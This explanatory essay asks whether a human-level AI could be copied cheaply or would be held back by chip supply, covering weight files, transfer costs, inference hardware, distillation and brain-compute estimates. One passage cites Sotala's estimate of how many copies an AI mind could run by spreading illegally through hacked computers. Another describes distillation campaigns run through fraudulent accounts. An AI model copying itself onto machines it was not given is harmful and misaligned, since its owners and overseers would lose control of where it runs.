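# Can human-level AI be copied cheaply, or would its hardware limit copying?

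## What has to be copied when an AI system is copied?

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a file of numbers, which holds everything the system learned during its development, and a set of specialised computer chips that use those numbers to do work. Anyone who has the file can copy it as they would a photo or a film, but the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a few companies can make them.

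For decades, writers on the future of AI have argued that if a machine had the abilities of a human professional, its owner, unlike the professional's employer, could copy it whenever there was more work to do. If they are right, the first such system could become millions of workers soon after it is completed, with large effects on wages and growth. If chips limit copying, the number of copies would grow more slowly or stop at a smaller total.

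### Weights, chips and tokens

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. During training, computers run the network on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode the network's knowledge and abilities. Developers go through this expensive process once per model. The weights then normally stay fixed, however many questions the model answers.

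Running a trained model to do work is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each new token requires another round of arithmetic with the weights, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Developers who use a company's model therefore pay by the token, both for what they send and for the response, as IBTimes UK explained in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

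Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second. "Compute" loosely means either. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and now a common yardstick, is a GPU, a kind of chip first designed for computer graphics. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the low precision that AI models use. AI chips also have high-bandwidth memory, which must hold the weights while the model runs, and the largest models need the combined memory of many chips.

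Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running it takes a few dozen. One loaded set of weights can also serve many users at the same time, so each running instance, meaning one stream of work, can use an even smaller share of the hardware.

### Duplicating the file and supplying the machine

The word "copying" runs together two different acts. A company can duplicate the learned information, which gives it another stored copy of the weights. Or it can provide another machine, or a share of one, on which the model runs. A thousand stored copies on a disk do no more work than one does, and a company that wants a thousand extra workers from its model may need no new stored copies at all, only more chips that hold the same weights. The cost of one more worker is then

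cost = *D* + *h* × *t*

where *D* is the cost of duplicating the weights and loading them, *h* is the hourly cost of the hardware that one running instance occupies (chips, electricity, buildings), and *t* is the number of hours it runs. The evidence on each term is different, and the sections that follow take them in turn.

The cost of making another copy does not include training, because the developer pays for training once, however many instances it runs. Training does add to the average cost per instance, but the amount falls as the number of instances grows. If training costs a billion dollars, it adds a million dollars per instance for a thousand instances and a thousand dollars per instance for a million. Epoch AI gives this as the reason companies can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

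The formula also assumes that a second worker adds as much as the first. Epoch AI's model of AI production makes the same assumption. For a given amount of training, doubling the compute for inference doubles the output, because it runs twice as many copies. Epoch AI lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions. Ten copies may repeat one another's work or wait for the same laboratory result.

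OpenAI's researchers already add AI workers by running more agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks on their own, without training a new model for each one. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives figures on their use that OpenAI published in November 2026. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. The agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from half a workday previously. Each added agent costs money for running time. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

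Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives roughly $420 for an agent's workday. This figure is crude because the price includes the seller's margin and the median researcher may not be the one who runs 5.7 agent workdays. An agent's workday is also not a worker-equivalent, which is the AI capacity that does as much of a given kind of work in a day as one human. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

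### Why copying might be easy, and why it might not

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of the optimistic view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages of digital minds, which includes "duplicability". The owner of a piece of software can quickly make any number of exact copies "to fill the available hardware base", whereas brains reproduce slowly and newborns are helpless and remember nothing their parents learned. Two other advantages on the list build on this one. Copies could pool what they learn, so that each of a billion instances of a program would know whatever any of them had found out in the past hour. A "copy clan", a group of identical programs with one goal, would also avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations. Bostrom added that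 minds must store memories in a common format to share them, which he did not expect of the first computer simulations of individual human brains.

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) compares copying a digital mind with raising a child. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two to three decades to become productive, and American parents spent an average of $216,000 to $252,000 over the first eighteen years. A digital mind can be copied very quickly, at no cost "other than access to the hardware required to run it". Hardware would limit the digital population, as food and medicine limit the human one.

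Sotala also estimated how many copies one mind might make if it spread illegally through other people's computers. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, drew around 10^15 FLOP/s from 290,000 machines, and the largest networks of hacked machines had about 350,000 members. If personal computers became a hundred times faster, a hacked network of that size would supply about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and a mind that needs 10^13 FLOP/s could run about 12,000 copies of itself.

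The result depends on the figure of 10^13 FLOP/s, which was a guess. Sotala listed estimates as low as 10^11 FLOP/s for an efficiently designed program, and between 10^18 and 10^25 for an "upload", a faithful simulation of one person's brain. The same hacked network could run about 1.2 million copies at 10^11 FLOP/s each, but at 10^18 it could not run even one at full speed. At 10^25, a single mind would need about ten billion H100 chips.

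That spread is the best support for the opposite intuition, that copying a human-level system would be more like raising a child than like copying a file. In the moderate form of this view, the weights can be copied, but each instance needs so much rare hardware that an owner who wants another worker has to wait for a factory to build the machine and then pay for it. In the radical form, there is no file to copy. A person's learning consists of physical changes in one particular brain, so nobody can read it out and write it into someone else, and a human-level AI might turn out to need hardware that learns in the same way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls such learning mortal computation.

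The radical form fails for the systems of 2026 because their weights are ordinary data. The moderate form is harder to dismiss, and people who stress the ease of copying do not really deny it. Bostrom limits the number of copies to what the available hardware can run, and Sotala concluded that the advantage depends on having enough hardware to run many minds. The two camps disagree about how much hardware exists relative to how much one mind needs. Sotala described one way this ratio could favour copying, which he and others call a hardware overhang. If chips improve faster than AI software, then by the time somebody writes the software for a human-level mind, the world may already have far more hardware than one such mind requires, and copies could fill it immediately.

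### What counts as human-level

A "human-level" system here means one that can do the work of a competent human professional, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do. The standard applies to each job separately, so a model might meet it in translation years before it does in architecture.

By late 2026 the best models can do much professional work to a professional standard, but they cannot yet take over a whole job. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, which took human freelancers 29 hours on average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the score is the share of projects in which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%. On 10 November 2026 it was 41.3%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Dutch news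 site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The index omits client conversations and projects that last for months, so it overstates how much of a freelancer's job the model could do.

A second measure is the length of the tasks that models can finish. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's summary of it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design tests that its staff could use, which takes judgment and has no answer key, and the staff found none of the designs good enough.

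Success on everyday tasks inside AI companies looks much lower than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, some 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark. That result depends heavily on the 80% standard, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for badly specified tasks. Still, an employer who cannot easily check the work would want a high success rate.

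Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a harder test that covers eleven fields from chip design to law.

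OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that historians may date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to about now, perhaps to his company's GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports this alongside the doubts of outside evaluators. If the test is whether AI can do a competent professional's whole job, the doubters have the stronger case for now. But a score that rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year leaves little reason to treat human-level AI as remote.

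### Three ways hardware could limit copying

Let *K* be the compute that exists and is available to run the system, and *k* the compute that each running instance needs. The number of instances that can run at once is *K* divided by *k*. Hardware can limit that number in three ways, which people often confuse.

One limit on copying is the cost of running each copy. If the chips and power for a copy cost more per hour than its work is worth, nobody will run it, even if many chips are idle. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, expected owners to keep adding copies until the next one earned only enough to pay for its hardware.

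Copies may be cheap to run and still multiply slowly. The file itself can be duplicated in minutes, but once existing chips are fully used, the number of running copies would grow only as fast as factories make more chips.

There could also be a limit on how many machines could run, which no amount of money would raise for a long time. For example, a trillion machines that each drew 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb, would need 100 terawatts, more than twenty-five times the average output of all the world's power stations.

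A fall in *k* loosens all three limits without any new chips. Prices suggest that this happens often. IBTimes UK reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

The price of a copy and the supply of chips could limit copying at different times. If far more chips existed than the first human-level AI needed (a hardware overhang), a company might fill every chip it could rent with copies within days. After that, the number of copies might grow no faster than new chips were delivered, even though each copy was cheap. If each copy instead needed a roomful of the newest chips, slow growth might be due more to the price of a copy than to a shortage of chip factories.

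## How cheaply can a trained model be duplicated?

The first term in the cost formula, *D*, depends mainly on the size of the file, which depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bits the file uses for each. A trillion parameters at one byte (eight bits) each take up one terabyte. A data-centre link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

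Real models come close to these round figures. The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes its Kimi models "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download their weights. Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in 958.52 GB of files, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, total 1.56 TB. Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight model, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, has the same number of parameters as K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

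K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, but its file is only 1.6 times as large because Moonshot stores most of its weights in about four bits each. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the weights are rounded, and Moonshot applied this rounding during the later stages of training so that the model would adapt to it. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* estimates that K3.1 Pro would take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits. Amazon offers its open model Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, at three levels of precision. The files are 626 GB, 1.17 TB and 2.22 TB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

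### The bill for one copy

K3's 1.56 TB takes about 21 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second and about 35 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sends the first 100 GB a month to the internet free and charges $0.09 per gigabyte for the next several terabytes, so sending K3 out once costs about $131. AWS charges nothing for data that arrives from the internet or moves from its storage to its own computers in the same region. A company that keeps its weights and chips in one region can therefore load the model onto a thousand machines without paying a transfer fee.

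The recipient also needs a disk. Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026) found that the price of a two-terabyte solid-state drive had at least doubled in a year because AI data centres were buying so many. A slower four-terabyte hard drive cost about $240, and either drive would hold K3.

The last step is to load the weights from storage into the memory of the chips, which sit idle in the meantime. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running a large Alibaba model with the open-source program vLLM, reports that a 1.45 TB file took 545 seconds to load, and that a change of settings cut this to 306 seconds. If the model occupied 36 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, the slower load would waste about $16 in rent.

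Making one copy of K3 therefore costs about $550, including a new solid-state drive and a paid transfer. That is not much more than a day of an OpenAI agent's work, which cost roughly $420 at list prices. Once loaded, one set of weights can serve many instances for months.

Free public distribution can be expensive in total, because the host pays for every download. QuantTrio asks for donations on the page for *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, and explains that large model files are expensive to host. At $0.05 per gigabyte, the lowest of Amazon's standard rates, ten thousand downloads of K3 would cost about $780,000. That would be a burden for volunteers, but it is only $78 a copy.

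### The bill for training

Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about 900,000 times the cost of copying K3, a different model. xAI has not published Grok 4's size, but if its file were ten times as large as K3's, a copy would cost about $5,500, and training would still have cost about 90,000 times as much.

The cost of training has probably risen since. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that pace, a leading model of autumn 2026 would cost roughly $1.5 billion to train, or nearly three million times the $550. This is an extrapolation, and the companies don't publish the true figures.

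Some training runs cost far less. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a copy at one byte per parameter costs about $470, again including a new drive, and the ratio of training cost to copying cost falls to about 12,000 to one. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

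Whichever estimate one takes, *D* is too small to affect how many copies an owner makes.

### Copying what a system has learned on the job

An AI system that has worked at a firm for a year may have learned things that its original weights do not contain. To duplicate the system with that experience, the firm must copy those things too.

Some of this learning may sit in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on the firm's own data while the original weights stay fixed. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the most common kind, LoRA, in 2021. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *d* columns. LoRA replaces *W* with

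*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The developer has to train and store 2*dr* new numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 7,168, the width of K3's attention layers, and *r* = 16, that means about 229,000 numbers in place of 51 million. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose weights took up 350 GB, Hu's group made an adapter of 35 MB. Such a file crosses a 10-gigabit link in a fraction of a second, but it works only with the weights on which the developer trained it.

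Much of what deployed systems remember is plain text. The software around the model saves notes on past work and gives the model the relevant ones when a new task begins. K3 can read at most a million tokens at once, which is about 750,000 words or 4.5 MB, roughly the size of a phone photo. A system's standing instructions are also text, and its tools are mostly ordinary programs.

Access to those tools is harder to duplicate. An agent may hold a password, a paid software licence or a seat on a trading platform, and a second agent needs permission from whoever controls that access. Two copies that share one mailbox may both reply to the same message.

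The state of a half-finished task is also easy to copy. Moonshot's K3 keeps nothing between turns of a conversation, so developers must send back the whole earlier exchange each time, including the model's private reasoning. In Moonshot's example, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can name them only because the developer's program has returned the reasoning along with the answer. Sending the same record to two machines running K3 therefore produces two copies of the model at the same point in the same task.

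While a model works, the chips also hold intermediate results computed from the text so far, which saves reprocessing that text for every new token. In vLLM's test, 70 GiB of chip memory had room for 25 conversations of 262,144 tokens each, or about 3 GB per conversation. An operator can send those 3 GB to another machine in a few seconds, or discard them and have the second machine recompute them from the text. If the agent is also using a computer, the operator can save an image of its disk and memory and start a second computer from that image. The operator cannot copy things outside the computer this way, such as a customer on the telephone or a sample in a laboratory freezer.

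Future systems may learn by changing their main weights as they work. Each copy of the experienced system would then be a full-size file again, and would still take 21 minutes to send. The difficult part would be combining what several copies had learned separately, the pooling that Bostrom foresaw. Copies can easily exchange written notes, but averaging the weights of copies that have diverged greatly usually produces a poor model.

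### Why exact copies give different answers

A digital copy can match the original in every bit, and the recipient can check that it does, whereas no comparable check exists for what a pupil has learned from a teacher. The usual method is to compare fingerprints, which are short codes that a standard procedure called SHA-256 computes from all of a file's bits. Hugging Face's *qwen3-moe / model.safetensors*, the page for one small model file, lists that file's fingerprint. If a single bit changes in transit, the recipient's computer computes a different one.

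People sometimes make inexact copies on purpose. QuantTrio's version of K3 stores most of the weights in 2.5 bits each, so the model fits on one server with eight chips. It differs slightly from the original and may do worse on some tasks.

Two exact copies will still often answer the same question differently, mostly because their operators want them to. A language model does not directly choose the next token. It computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

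*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A number *T*, called the temperature, controls how random the draw is. At *T* = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and as *T* approaches 0 it nearly always picks the token with the highest score. Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at a temperature of 1, which is also the default for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Once two copies have drawn different tokens, their answers diverge, since each later token depends on the earlier ones. An owner can therefore give one hard problem to ten copies and keep the best answer.

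At temperature 0, a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice it often does not. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a Qwen model at temperature 0 and asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

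The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (0.1 + 1,000) − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,000.1 to 1,000, but it computes 0.1 + (1,000 − 1,000) as 0.1. AI servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Most of these differences are too small to matter, but a difference can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores.

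He's group rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Operators can therefore run identical copies that also behave identically, if they accept slower service. Amazon went further with Ergo, a system for the main phase of training that is "bitwise deterministic", meaning that repeating a run gives exactly the same weights.

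### Distillation: imitating a model without its weights

Someone who cannot obtain a model's weights can still try to reproduce its behaviour through distillation, which means training a second model, the student, to imitate the answers of the first, the teacher.

The copier first needs a student, often an open-weight model that already handles language well. The next step is to assemble many prompts that cover the skills worth having, send them to the teacher through its ordinary paid service and save the replies. A program or another model then discards the bad replies, for example computer code that fails its tests. Finally the copier trains the student on what remains. For each reply, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

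*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | prompt, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. *L* falls as the student comes to find the teacher's replies more likely.

The student learns more if the copier can also see the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who popularised distillation in 2015, tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When they trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then repeated this training without any images of the digit 3. After they corrected the small network's bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities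 of "3" that the large network gave to certain 2s and 8s. Companies that sell access to their models mostly withhold these probabilities, and many also hide part of the model's reasoning, so an outsider has less to learn from than Hinton's small network had.

How much an outsider can still obtain depends on the replies used for training. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley trained small open models on replies from ChatGPT. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and skill showed that the models had picked up its confident style and hardly any of its ability, except on tasks that the training replies covered heavily.

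DeepSeek had much better results in January 2025 with replies that contained full worked reasoning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some 800,000 samples, most of them from its own R1 model. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times as large. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size to reason by trial and error, it reached only 47%. Distillation can therefore pass on a way of working through problems at a small fraction of the cost of discovering it. It does not pass on anything the prompts did not cover, and a small student can store fewer facts. The student also has different weights, so the teacher's adapters do not fit it.

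Leading laboratories now treat distillation as a threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported the same month that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model to try to extract its reasoning, and OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

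These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest, and the number of exchanges does not show how much ability the students gained. But exchanges on this scale would have been affordable. If each of the 16 million replies had been 2,000 tokens long, they would have cost $800,000 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic then charged for output from its Opus models. The copier also has to build a student model or use an existing one. K3 scored within a few points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many of the tests that Moonshot published in July, but such scores do not show how much a developer took from a rival and how much it achieved through its own training.

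### Secrecy, licences and security

Outsiders who want a leading closed model must wait for an open model to match it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, judging by the length of the tasks they can complete. Distillation may partly explain why the delay is so short.

Open weights come with conditions too. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model free of charge. But a business that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The earlier K2 licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Published weights alone are also not enough to repeat the training. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found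 that none included the full recipe for its training data.

The size of a closed model's file gives its owner a small advantage over thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, because a file that large takes a long time to steal over a slow connection. At one megabyte per second, copying 1.56 TB would take 18 days, long enough for someone to notice. The delay exists only because Anthropic imposes it, and the company can still make its own copies at the full speed of its network.

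## What hardware does a running copy need?

A copy can run only if its weights are in fast memory close to the processors, because the processors reread the weights for every token the model writes. Disks are too slow for this. A trillion-parameter model at four bits per weight takes up 500 GB, and a good solid-state drive reads about 14 GB a second, so reading the weights once would take about 36 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the high-bandwidth memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips delivers 576 TB a second, enough to read the same weights in under a thousandth of a second.

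### How many chips one model fills

The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At one byte per weight, such a model takes up 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so holding the weights takes 13 of them. AMD's newer MI455X has 432 GB and Nvidia's competing Rubin has 288 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, so three of AMD's chips or four of Nvidia's would be enough.

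These are minimums, since 13 H100s would have only 40 GB left over for everything else the model needs while it runs. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) warns that eight chips with 192 GB each have about enough memory for the weights of Kimi K3, whose files total 1.56 TB, and none for running the model. AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GB each, leaving roughly 740 GB free. For regular service, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack. Each chip holds part of the model and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the model runs more efficiently when many chips share a fast network.

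### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt at once and store the intermediate results in the conversation's working memory, or KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the weights and the whole KV cache again.

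Each stage is limited by either how fast the chips do arithmetic or how fast they fetch data, so Epoch AI's calculation uses the longer of the two times. Its example is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, running on a GB200 rack with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. *B* is the number of conversations the rack handles together in a batch.

For the prompts, the rack reads the weights only once, so arithmetic takes most of the time, about 1 millisecond per conversation. For the answers, it reads the weights a thousand times, once per token, which takes 868 milliseconds however many conversations are in the batch. Each conversation also has about 280 MB of working memory, and fetching that for every token adds 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer. The arithmetic of writing adds about another 0.5. While the chips wait for data for one batch's answers, they can do the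 arithmetic for the next batch's prompts, so the two kinds of work overlap. One full cycle then takes

*T* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds.

### Why later instances cost less than the first

A cycle takes the rack 870 milliseconds with one conversation. With 100 conversations it takes 919 milliseconds, or about 9 each, and with 870 it takes 1,305, or 1.5 each, which is the minimum. Beyond about 870 conversations the chips have no spare computing capacity, so each new one adds 1.5 milliseconds to the cycle and everyone waits longer.

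The formula overstates how much data a single conversation needs. K2.6 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts of which each token uses only a few. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* reports that 32 billion of the model's trillion weights are active for any one token. A single conversation therefore needs far less than 500 GB of data per token, though hundreds of conversations together use nearly all of it. The owner must still pay for enough memory to hold the entire model before the first instance can run. At $3 an hour per chip, 13 H100s cost $39 an hour whether they serve one instance or fifty.

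Real machines are slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared it with 111 measured runs of a similar model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That reduces the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second each, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept, one rack could run about 11,000 streams at once.

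The same effect appears on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer. The model page *Muse Glimmer NVFP4* gives speeds on it for Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. One stream ran at 12.1 tokens a second, and eight streams together produced 92.2, so each lost only about 5% of its speed. Speculative decoding raised the total for eight streams to 300.7. In this method, a small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights, which saves a pass for each correct guess.

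This advantage shrinks quickly as conversations get longer. When prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the largest useful batch drops from about 870 conversations to 130. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, typical of agents working on large software projects, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce only a fortieth as many output tokens. A rack could then sustain about 300 streams, or four per chip. This figure is pessimistic because the calculation assumes that the chips process the whole prompt again for every 1,000 tokens of output. Operators can avoid much of that work by saving an agent's working memory between steps, but this requires storage.

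On smaller machines, memory often runs out first. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that four Nvidia GB300 chips with the model loaded have room for 26.8 million tokens of working memory, or about 204 conversations at the full length of 128,000 tokens. To add another conversation of that length, the operator has to pause one or buy more chips.

This sharing depends on the instances having the same weights. A customer's adapter reduces it only a little, because all the instances still share the base model. If every instance changed its main weights as it learned on the job, as a person's brain does, each would need its own loaded model and its own 13 chips. The owner could still copy any of them, but each copy would cost as much as a first instance.

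### Which chips can run the same model

A weights file is not tied to any make of chip. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips: Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), each needs its own optimisations, and the company aims for answers of equal quality on all of them. To use a new chip, its engineers have to rewrite and test the software that runs the model, but they do not have to train the model again.

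That work can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and for about a week some Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A second fault lay in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. Those instructions had mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the machine could get different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Anthropic had worked around this in 2024. When its engineers removed the workaround, they exposed another error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The company's routine tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

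Open models have made it faster to move between chips. K3 has a new form of attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens, and existing programs could not reuse its working memory in their usual way. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) reported that its developers were finishing the necessary software with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. K3 ran on both chipmakers' hardware the day Moonshot published the weights. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot had also chosen a number format that many kinds of chip support. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the small hosting company, which had no agreement with Moonshot, served the model that same day using the public download and free software.

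Large models can also run on desktop computers instead of data-centre chips. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 800 billion parameters and runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each, or on four 256 GB machines that cost about $38,000 together, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). Smaller models fit on one gaming card. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that an 18 GB version of Muse Glimmer and its 5 GB draft model fit together on Nvidia's RTX 5090. These machines have slower memory than data-centre chips and serve fewer instances, so they suit a firm that wants a few private copies better than one that wants thousands. A copy needs a large amount of fast memory attached to processors that are good at multiplying big tables of numbers. Several companies make such hardware, though the best of it is scarce.

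### How much compute would match a human brain?

Today's models cannot do everything a professional does, so we cannot determine from their hardware needs how much a human-level system would require. The brain is the only example of such a system, and researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would match it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much compute would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, given the right software (*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020). He relied most on counting the brain's signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each cell fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point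 operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this range would probably cover learning too, and that the brain's other, mostly slower, forms of signalling would not add much.

Carlsmith also checked the range in other ways, such as comparing part of the brain with software that does a similar job. An image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If the network would have to be 100 times larger to see as well as a person, and this task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain corresponds to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He called these percentages very made-up, and other plausible choices gave anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

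Another check used the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute by erasing bits the way a computer does.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. By his best guess, a single H100 can do the necessary arithmetic. He warned that the estimate leaves out memory and how fast a machine can move data. His figure is also not a minimum, since a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

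### Would one gaming card be enough?

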